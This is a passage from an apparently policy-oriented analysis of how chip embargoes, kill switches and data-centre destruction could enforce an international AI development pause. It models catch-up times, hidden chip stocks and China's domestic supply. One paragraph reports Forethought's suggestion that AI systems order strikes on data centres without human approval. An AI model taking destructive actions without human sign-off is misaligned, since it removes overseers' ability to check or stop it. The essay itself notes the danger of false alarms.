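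Chips also differ from enriched uranium in who owns them and how they are used. Uranium at 60 per cent has very little civilian use. Iran is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that agreed not to build nuclear weapons and then produced and accumulated it, so the stock was itself a warning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, by contrast, could belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. Several firms might own parts of a national stock, and all of them would lose income if the government gave it up, whereas Iran had earned almost nothing from the uranium it shipped to Russia. Proposals to store or destroy chips before a breakout therefore copy the most effective part of the 2015 deal, but would require a much more expensive concession.

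Three differences make an embargo more effective against chips than against uranium over several years. Chips break and become outdated within years, while uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Uranium can sit unused in a tunnel, but a working cluster needs a large power supply and gives off heat. North Korea and Iran could also produce their own material, whereas very few countries can make advanced chips. These differences help much less against a run that ends in one to three months.

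A violator that already holds nuclear material still needs time to build a weapon, and other states can use that time to respond. They would not have that time after a forbidden training run. North Korea tested its first bomb more than three years after it said it had separated the plutonium. In 2022 a State Department official estimated that Iran would need about a year to build a weapon, not counting the time needed to produce the uranium.

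## Formal models and treaty scenarios of a cut in supply after breakout

North Korea and Iran show what an embargo did in two cases. A formal model can show how the result would change if the violator held more chips or if other states reacted sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model by Gan, describes two countries that pause AI development together, though one may later resume in secret. The model calculates how long the other country has to respond. With a small change, it also gives a rough estimate of how much time an embargo would add.

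### A follower catching up with a paused leader

One country, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower, when both stop. Gan measures capability on an index that runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader pauses at 0 and the follower at −0.058. If the follower resumes in secret, its capability rises each month by

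own research + diffusion = a × e^(γt) × 10^B + δ × (L − B)

Here L is the leader's capability, B is the follower's, and t is the number of months since the pause began. The follower's own research starts from a = 0.0016 and grows at the rate γ as the country adds chips. The factor 10^B reflects the help that better AI gives to AI research. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, closes a share δ, or 10.6 per cent, of the remaining gap each month.

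At the moment of breakout, diffusion adds 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research only 0.0014. The follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead. At the initial combined speed it would take under eight months, but diffusion fades as the follower runs out of things to copy, and its own research grows too slowly to make up the difference.

More chips shorten the catch-up time by speeding up the follower's own research. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, because it keeps installing chips for permitted work. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles once a year. After 12 months of compliance, the follower has four times as many chips and does research twice as fast, and catch-up time falls to 8.6 months. After 24 months, it has sixteen times as many chips, and catch-up time is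 5.7 months. The gap in capability is the same as on the first day, so a government that tracked only the gap would miss the change.

In this model, the leader responds to a breakout by restarting its own programme, so the response window is the catch-up time minus the restart delay. An embargo could still help by slowing the follower, which would give the leader longer to discover the breakout and restart. Suppose the follower breaks out 12 months into the pause and the leader finds out ten months later. A ten-month delay would have been soon enough if the breakout had come at the start of the pause, but in this case the follower has already been ahead for more than a month when the leader finds out.

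### How short a window an agreement can survive

As the window shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring to deter a breakout, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Gan calculates that point from payoffs in arbitrary units. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully, and 1.0 if both race.

If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month, the chance of catching a violator within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A violator caught within the window ends up in a race. A successful breakout is worth 2.2 more than a race, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more. Breaking out therefore has no higher expected value than cooperating if m × w is at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or about 0.383.

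Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 for every unit of m. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. The shortest window for which that much monitoring is enough is 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months with unrounded figures. Catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring needed would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

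These numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from another group's scenario, derives the share of diffusion from them, and acknowledges having no evidence on which to base the national payoffs. The date is sensitive to the model's inputs. A two-month delay in responding brings it forward to month 10.9, while halving the cost of monitoring moves it back to month 31.8. Gan also assumes what counts as losing. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the top of the index first. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

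The fall in catch-up time is more robust than the date. Catch-up time falls because the gap is fixed while the stock of chips grows, and it does so in every variant Gan tries that has a window.

### Freezing the follower's supply on the day it breaks out

Gan tests a partial restriction on hardware and finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to 13.3. The paper does not cover a complete cut, but the same equation can represent one if the follower's computing power stays constant from the day of the breakout. This assumes an immediate embargo with no smuggling, inventories or domestic production. The table compares Gan's catch-up times, in months, with new solutions of the equation under this assumption.

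| Breakout after | Supply continues (Gan) | Supply frozen at once | Time gained | Time gained if the freeze takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months of compliance | 12.0 | 15.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 8.6 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 24 months | 5.7 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

(The gains are calculated before rounding.)

Even a perfect embargo adds only three months at the start and less than one month after two years. If denial lags by three months, which is short compared with past chip controls, the gain after two years is about a week.

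The gain shrinks because an embargo blocks only growth after the breakout. Without one, the follower's research speed would have doubled in a 12-month dash, but risen by only about 39 per cent in a dash of 5.7 months. At the breakout, the follower also holds sixteen times its original stock, and fifteen-sixteenths of those chips arrived legally during the pause.

In this model, limiting chips during the pause would delay a breakout far more than an embargo afterwards. If the follower's stock had not grown while it complied, a breakout after 24 months would still take 12 months, even if imports resumed unhindered that day. That is 6.3 months longer than in Gan's main case, while a perfect embargo after the breakout began would add only 0.8 months.

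The follower could also make up for some of the lost supply. At full speed, a country in the model uses half of its computing power for research and most of the rest to serve customers. If the follower moved all of its computing power into research on the day of a perfect embargo at the start of the pause, it would catch up in 12.6 months instead of 15.1. The embargo would then have delayed it by less than three weeks.

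Denial delays a stronger rival even less. Gan also considers a follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind and learns nothing through diffusion. It catches up in 4.4 months at the start and 1.2 months after two years. A perfect embargo would add about 19 days in the first case and little more than a day in the second.

A credible promise of denial could still help hold the agreement together. If both countries knew that a perfect embargo would follow any breakout, and the payoffs did not change, the follower's window would stay above 6.89 months until about month 23, four months longer than without the promise. Gan finds a larger effect, to month 25.5, if both sides also commit to the same amount of safety research. That commitment makes cooperation more valuable but does not slow a violator.

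All of these figures probably overstate how much denial would help in many real breakouts, because the model's catch-up time includes months of research as well as training. A state that already knew how to build the forbidden model would need only the final training run, which could take a few weeks, so an embargo would block even less growth in its chip stock. A chip embargo also does not slow diffusion. Halving diffusion at the start of the pause would add 2.9 months, nearly as much as a perfect embargo.

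### A hidden project that needs years

Denying chips to a violator matters much more when it has few chips and a great deal of work left. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes such a case. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and delay superintelligence until 2040. They take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move both into data centres that each side can audit. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but does not expect it to happen.

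*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports the scenario's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly through customer records and the size of the data centres. The post also reports the scenario's calculation that a government using the remaining 1.5 per cent for a secret military AI project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

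In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has some 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research and development. The 500,000 figure is plausible for such a scenario. One author estimates that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power, or a million H100-equivalents. If China held a tenth of the world total, as it does now, 1.5 per cent of its chips would be 300,000.

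A decade is plausible because the covert project has to reach capabilities that nobody has yet built, with perhaps a two-hundredth of the computing power that the rest of the world was using for AI research. Its 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete the largest training run known today in about a month. But if just one step required a three-month run on 10 million chips, that step would take the project five years.

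Suppose the whole project requires 5 million chip-years. With 500,000 chips, it would take ten years. If smuggling added another 500,000 chips every year, the project would finish in about 3.6 years, so cutting off the smuggling would delay it by more than six years. Supply at the same rate relative to the starting stock makes almost no difference to a short run. A state with 100,000 chips and a month of work left would save about one day by importing another 100,000 a year.

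Over a decade, wear also matters. If 5 per cent of the hidden chips failed each year and the project could not replace them, it would take 14 years instead of ten. If 10 per cent failed each year, the rate implied by Meta's failure record if nobody repaired anything, the project would never finish. The success of a project this long could therefore depend on replacement chips and spare parts.

Better algorithms could make the project much faster than the decade estimate. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, the remaining 5 million chip-years of work would shrink so quickly that the project would finish in less than two years on the chips it started with. Plan A makes this harder to prevent because it requires companies to publish their research, which anyone hiding chips could read. Plan A therefore calls for legal AI to improve mainly through additional chips, which inspectors can watch,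 and for slower development of new algorithms. The decade estimate depends on how well this slowdown works.

One of the *AI 2040* authors puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to respond, at around 20 per cent, but considers the collapse of the deal a bigger danger. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the authors' estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. For chips already held, a collapse would be worse than a covert project, since each government would have its whole legal stock available.

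### Why new and existing chips need different responses

The covert project and the open breakout require different tools. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing monitored chips from being used for forbidden work, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. Export controls help only with the second problem.

If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the hidden stock cannot grow after the agreement begins. This makes the search for old chips easier, because inspectors need to find them only once, at the start. But any chips they miss remain a danger for as long as the chips work.

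The problems also become harder at different rates as the FLOP needed for a dangerous model falls. For monitored chips, the members have a fallback at any scale, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility. For new chips, they can halt production at the few factories that make them. Nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that will probably stay true for some years. If the necessary FLOP fell far enough, secret factories would become feasible and this fallback would weaken, though the factories would still be easier to find than the sites that used their chips. The members have no such fallback for hidden chips, and investigators have to check more buildings as the necessary site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

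Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten survey, only three include export controls on AI chips, while seven include on-site inspectors and four include kill switches, which would disable chips remotely. The survey considers only whether each measure is technically feasible and leaves aside sovereignty, which is the main difficulty in an open breakout. A facility with a single power switch is easy to shut down if the host government agrees, but a government that has just expelled the inspectors is unlikely to agree.

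Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty. They first offer security and access to AI infrastructure to states that join their agreement. For states that refuse or cheat, they list export controls on chips and the inputs for making them, then sanctions and visa bans, and finally disruption of the forbidden project. This order makes sense for a state with few chips. Without imports, such a state may never have enough for a dangerous run, and the coalition has time to see whether pressure works.

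For a state with a large stock, the order puts the slowest measures first. On 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run would pass the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. If the coalition waited a month for export controls to work before trying anything else, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would finish in that time. Only the last response on the list affects chips the state already has, so the coalition would have to prepare it from the start and might have to use it first.

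The draft tries to keep decisions fast by limiting the number of governments involved. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. Those are also the two countries best able to break out. If one did, the Council would be unlikely to agree on a response, and the other country would probably have to act alone with whatever measures it had prepared.

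### Data centres that a rival can destroy

Plan A is meant to solve this problem by setting out in advance how the chips would be destroyed. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the chips that countries add after the deal would be destroyed if the deal broke down. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each country could also hold a kill switch for its rival's chips.

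The locations are meant to make the chips easy to destroy and war unlikely. The United States could not defend a site in Mongolia against China, so its best option in a crisis would be to destroy the equipment while withdrawing. If the sites were on home soil, a rival would have to attack another great power's territory or leave the chips alone. The paper calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

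Unlike an embargo, this would reduce the violator's stock, and it could do so during a training run. It would not remove the whole stock, because each country would also keep a reserve in "cold storage" that the other side could not threaten, so that both had something to return to. These reserves are meant to be small. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, they would be divided according to the balance of power before the deal, with 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else.

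Even a small reserve could support a breakout. If the reserves together held a tenth of the 200 million H100-equivalents that exist in the scenario by 2029, China's 8 per cent share of the reserves would be 1.6 million. Once installed, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under three weeks. Such a run might be far behind the frontier by then, but it would be twice the size of the largest known today.

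### The danger of a growing legal stock

Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to Plan A, objects mainly to the number of chips it would let countries accumulate, because they could fuel a much faster intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, if the deal failed. Under the plan, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

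Gan's model shows the same effect with smaller numbers. Under its square-root rule, a tenfold increase in computing power makes research about three times as fast, rather than five times, and a hundredfold increase would still shorten a year of research to about five weeks. The algorithms that Plan A publishes but forbids would add to the danger, because a violator could start using them at once.

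At such speeds, the outcome would depend on destroying the chips in time. Forethought doubts that governments could detect a violation within days, and thinks a violator might first disable the kill switches or send troops to protect its data centres. The violator might also copy its new model elsewhere before the chips were destroyed. With more than two powerful countries, one government might have to rely on a rival to destroy a third country's chips.

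Forethought worries most that a government would choose not to destroy a violator's data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. By 2040, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States. After mutual destruction, it would have only the reserves, leaving it with a tenth as much as the United States. China would therefore suffer enormous economic losses and enter the race that followed in a weaker position. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the automated industry that had grown up around them.

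Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the strikes without human approval. That would remove the delay and much of the doubt about whether a government would act, but it would also make a false alarm far more dangerous. Gan's model avoids this problem by assuming that every reported violation is real, which an actual treaty could not do. A mistaken strike would do far more harm than a mistaken embargo, which governments can lift.

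Forethought prefers instead to stop adding chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario proposed a similar plan with heavy restrictions on chip supply, and guessed that it might gain 15 to 30 years. A co-author of the scenario replied that this was among about five plans that could compete with theirs. In Gan's terms, the plan would keep catch-up time from falling as the follower's stock grew.

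Such a plan has drawbacks. Better software, unlike a data centre, can leak to a covert project, and a hidden stock of chips matters more when everyone else has fewer. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be negligible in a world with hundreds of millions of legal chips, but it might be the most powerful one left if other countries had dismantled theirs. Forethought still favours starting with a limit on chips because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could build more data centres if the limit proved too strict, but if they had allowed too many, they would have to persuade the owners to destroy them.

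## Later runs, experiments and deployment under a cut in supply

After its first forbidden run, a state will want to use the model and train a better one. Under an embargo, the computing power for both has to come from chips it already holds or can make at home. The more computing power this later work needs, the more the embargo limits the state.

### A run ten times larger

If a violator cannot add chips, a follow-on run with ten times the FLOP takes ten times as long. The largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a successor ten times larger would need 5 × 10²⁷. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1.12 million H100-equivalents would finish it in 129 days, and a cluster of 100,000 would finish it in 1,447 days, or about four years.

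Four years is far longer than 8.6 months, the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. To finish within that limit, a state needs about 550,000 H100-equivalents working together, more than twice as many as China could probably link today.

Even a stock of 1.12 million chips would not keep up with frontier training for long. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training grows fivefold a year, which implies a tenfold increase about every 17 months. The larger stock could easily handle one such increase, but after a second, a training run would require 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and take three and a half years.

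Better algorithms shorten these times. The table shows how soon a state could match a model that would need 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, if it starts training at the best moment.

| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | 100,000 chips | 250,000 chips | 1.12 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 months | 19 months | 4 months |
| 1.5-fold | 44 months | 19 months | 4 months |
| Threefold | 27 months | 17 months | 4 months |
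| Sixfold | 20 months | 14 months | 4 months |

Fast algorithmic progress more than halves the wait for a state with 100,000 chips. How much an embargo affects that state's later runs therefore depends heavily on whether its researchers can keep improving algorithms with the chips they have.

A better model also doesn't always need a larger run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, because it put more effort into the training that follows pretraining. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that many took "considerably less", as quoted by backslashN. A violator could similarly improve its first model through further reinforcement learning, in steps that each take weeks. But Epoch thinks that, counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more computing power on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, so a smaller final run may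 not reduce the total computing power a model needs.

### The experiments behind a new model

Developers use most of their research computing for work other than the final training run, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating training data and training models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split for three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their research computing costs when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP used to train each model, the likely chip utilisation and the hourly price of renting a chip.

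The last column below applies each company's ratio to a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents that wants to develop a model with a final run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Company | Research computing costs | Share spent on final runs | Time to develop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 4.1 years |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216 million | 12.3% | 3.2 years |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | 22.6% | 21 months |

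The final run accounts for less than five months of each total. Denain and Wu caution that spending is an imperfect measure of FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. That matters less here, because an embargo makes chip time scarce, and spending measures chip time fairly well. The MiniMax figure is the least reliable, since it drops to about 12 per cent without the company's Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain.

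These ratios probably overstate the work needed to build the first forbidden model. A state could do many of the experiments before the breakout, or copy methods that other developers had already tested. Denain and Wu similarly argue that commercial rivals could reproduce a frontier model for a fraction of the original cost if they learned what worked. For a successor more advanced than anything other countries had built, the violator would have less to copy and would have to do more of the exploration itself.

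A scattered stock of chips is also less of a handicap for a long research programme than for a single large run, because experiments are easier to spread across sites. China's many small data centres would be hard to join for frontier training, but each could test ideas separately. If China used 250,000 H100-equivalents for the final run and the other 1.5 million or so for experiments, the final run would get about 14 per cent of the total, close to the share that Z.ai gives to the final run.

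### Whether algorithms can improve without more chips

Anthropic argues that better algorithms cannot replace computing power, because researchers need chips to discover them. With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments, find more improvements and use its better models to speed up further research. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms, but calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

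Companies with few chips also face this problem. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that laboratories with a tenth of the frontier's computing power can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, which may reduce the computing power they need severalfold but probably not tenfold. These laboratories seem no better than the leading ones at inventing new methods, and many of the most important methods came from OpenAI and Google. Copying can still be quick. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

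The opposing view is that AI systems will do enough research to make up for the shortage of chips. This depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this elasticity, with contradictory results. In its main model the two are strong substitutes, so AI progress could accelerate without more chips. In a second model, experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, and the elasticity falls to about zero, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips.

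Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also find the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at frontier scale, but developers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and more research could improve those predictions. The team includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and calls for more data from inside the companies to settle the question.

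A formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses falls between these extremes. It makes the speed of software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. If labour grows tenfold and the number of chips stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If both grow tenfold, it becomes ten times as fast. An embargo would therefore take away much of the benefit of automated research but leave a substantial gain.

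Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below 50 per cent, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. Outsiders can't easily check either figure, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

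According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. By the same formula, if research computing quadrupled in a year with no change in labour, progress would become about 1.9 times as fast. A violator under embargo would miss that speedup, but its progress would not fall below its old speed unless it moved research chips to other work. Giving up half of its research chips would slow progress by only 27 per cent.

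Automated research could keep accelerating on the same chips if better AI added enough to the research workforce to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues summarise this balance in a number, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

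Those estimates leave out the possible shortage of chips. If only labour grows, multiplying the estimates by Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55 gives a range of 0.66 to 1.05, so progress on a frozen fleet would probably fade. This calculation roughly combines two separate models and assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. If they did, the range would be higher.

On this evidence, an embargo would slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. For a state under embargo, a threefold yearly improvement may be a better guess than a sixfold one, but no direct measurement supports either figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, which would help narrow the range.

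### How many copies the held chips can run

When training ends, the chips become available for deployment. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents and its new model uses 10¹¹ parameters per token. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At 10 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs about 10¹⁹ useful operations per second and produces 50 million tokens per second. That is enough to run a million copies of the model at 50 tokens per second each, several times faster than a person reads.

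The calculation assumes that arithmetic limits speed, but when a model generates text, memory bandwidth is often the tighter limit, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token. At 8 bits each, 10¹¹ parameters take up 100 gigabytes, and an H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. If each copy had to read the parameters separately, the cluster could generate only about 33 tokens per second per chip, far below the 500 in the example.

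Operators run many copies of a model together so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each copy. But the chip also has to read each copy's stored record of the text processed so far. Copies that work with long documents or large programs have longer records, so the same chips can run fewer of them.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models both limits and adjusts the results to match real tests. It estimates how many tokens the world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips could have generated at the end of 2025 with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model. Blackwell is Nvidia's generation after the H100, and those chips amounted to about 8.5 million H100-equivalents. Kimi uses about 32 billion parameters per token, so the last column below divides the output by three to fit the larger model in the example.

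| Input for every 1,000 tokens written | Output of all Blackwell chips | Copies on 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second | 1.5 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens per second | 450,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens per second | 40,000 |

A million copies is therefore plausible for short tasks on modern equipment, but tens of thousands is more realistic for agents that keep a lot of text in context. The conversion is crude because the size of the stored record depends on a model's design as well as on how many parameters it uses.

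Actual H100s would do worse than the top row. SemiAnalysis measured them running a model with 70 billion parameters at 877 to 1,848 tokens per second per chip, with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. These figures seem to include input tokens, because generating 1,848 output tokens per second would require about twice the chip's memory speed. If so, only one token in nine is output, and 100,000 H100s could run about 140,000 to 290,000 copies of the larger model. If the model is good enough, that is still a large workforce compared with the leading AI companies, which employ only thousands of researchers.

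The violator could increase these numbers by training a smaller model on the outputs of its new one. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the originals, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. The smaller models do worse at recalling facts and on some other tests.

Serving an entire economy takes far more computing power. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 23 million per second, including input. The cluster's 50 million tokens per second is about twice that rate. The world was processing around 5 billion per second, a hundred times the cluster's output. So 100,000 chips might be enough for a research programme or a cyber campaign, but they could not supply a frontier model to most of a large country's workplaces.

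An embargo thus does not affect the first large deployment but limits its growth. The violator falls behind faster than a comparison of chip counts would show. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If those rates continued for two years, the rest of the world would pull ahead of a fleet that gained no new chips by a factor of about 7 in computing power and about 21 in the ability to run agents.

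*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of computing power for training, experiments or running models as a possible bottleneck for AI research. If a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents used half of them to run copies of a model, a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take eight years instead of four.

### How much Chinese factories could replace

Most countries make no advanced AI chips, so a complete embargo would stop their stock from growing. China is the main exception among states that face export controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. If those chips could all train together, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a few days.

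Many of these chips depend on foreign parts, especially high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The table uses Epoch's production estimates. It counts each Ascend 950 as 0.5 H100s and each older 910C as 0.76.

| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese memory slower than HBM | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
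| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. If a complete embargo followed, Huawei would have only Chinese memory, enough for around 500,000 H100-equivalents a year at the 2026 rate. The estimate derived earlier from SemiAnalysis data puts suspect trade in finished Nvidia chips at 620,000 or more in 2026. Adding Huawei's whole output brings China's inflow that year to about 1.5 million, of which domestic parts could supply roughly a third. Including smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon would raise that share somewhat.

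The domestic supply is less useful for training than that total implies. Three-quarters of it is the Ascend 950PR, which Huawei designed for the input-processing stage of deployment, where slow memory matters least. Epoch also reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for a model called R2 on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. However, Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on domestic chips, which suggests that the difficulties can be overcome.

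CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is on course to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, according to forecasts that Epoch uses. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a report that CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, a more advanced type of HBM. Epoch calculates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. That would match what China would have lost to the embargo in 2026, but would be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's annual output by then.

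Measured by memory speed, Huawei's 2028 output would equal 2.8 million H100s, nearly three times the figure measured by arithmetic speed. Memory often limits how many copies of a model a chip can run, so domestic production would weaken an embargo's effect on deployment sooner than its effect on training.

Processor factories are a smaller obstacle to volume. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have the capacity to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Huawei needed at most 20,000 to make millions of Ascend processor dies a month. But the chips are likely to be worse than TSMC's, because SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI expects SMIC to fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area until at least 2030. In 2025, Epoch cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared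 with 90 per cent at TSMC.

These limits make equipment a better long-term target for an embargo than finished chips, particularly if exporters also stop servicing the machines China already has. If China kept enough access to equipment to expand production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under Epoch's optimistic scenario. That year's output would be several times China's present stock, so an embargo that ignored equipment might achieve little by the end of the decade.

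Domestic chip production would modestly help a violator with later runs. With a frozen stock of 1.12 million H100-equivalents, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take three and a half years. If the violator made another 500,000 a year and added them to the run as they arrived, it would finish in about two years and four months.

### Whether the first model is decisive

If one forbidden model is enough to give its owner a lasting advantage, these limits come too late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. She calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. By then, an embargo would barely have begun to delay the next large run of a violator with 100,000 chips. Chan and colleagues add that a state could use an intelligence explosion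 to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

Some dangerous uses don't require an intelligence explosion. Anthropic believes a government could, within weeks, field a new capability for finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms. Its Mythos Preview model could already find vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. A violator running a few thousand copies of such a model could do serious damage before the first cancelled chip shipment would have arrived.

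The case for export denial is that a lead in AI has to be maintained. Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line, in which adoption across the economy and the armed forces matters as well as the quality of the best model. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI might speed up technological progress only gradually, because physical experiments and new supply chains take time. They also think that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion. If a violator needs several more generations of models, or millions of copies running for years, its stock of chips will severely limit it, provided that other states keep adding chips and resume their own research.

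The two positions are partly about different dangers. The first model may well be decisive for cyberattacks, so an embargo offers little protection against them. A state seeking military or economic dominance through mass deployment would soon fall behind if it had only 100,000 chips and no chip industry. The hardest case is a model that can automate AI research, because its owner might use the first generation to design the second with far less computing power. Cotra's extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, and Tadepalli's formula suggests that Anthropic's acceleration owed much to additional chips, which an embargo would deny to a violator. A one-year explosion is therefore less likely on a fixed stock of chips than at a company that keeps adding them, though the evidence is too thin to rule it out. An embargo offers less protection if the violator already has a large stock.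 With 1.12 million chips, it could complete a training run ten times larger than any known today in about four months, without further imports or better algorithms.

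## Controls that reach computing power a state already uses

An embargo does not disable working chips, so stopping a run in progress requires a control that acts on chips already in use. Other states could cut off a violator's access to chips it rents abroad within hours or days, but this would not affect the chips it has at home. Licences built into chips could restrict some of those, but not the ones already sold without the feature. Suppliers could also withdraw software and repairs at once, but this would have little effect on a run that lasts only weeks.

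### Chips rented abroad

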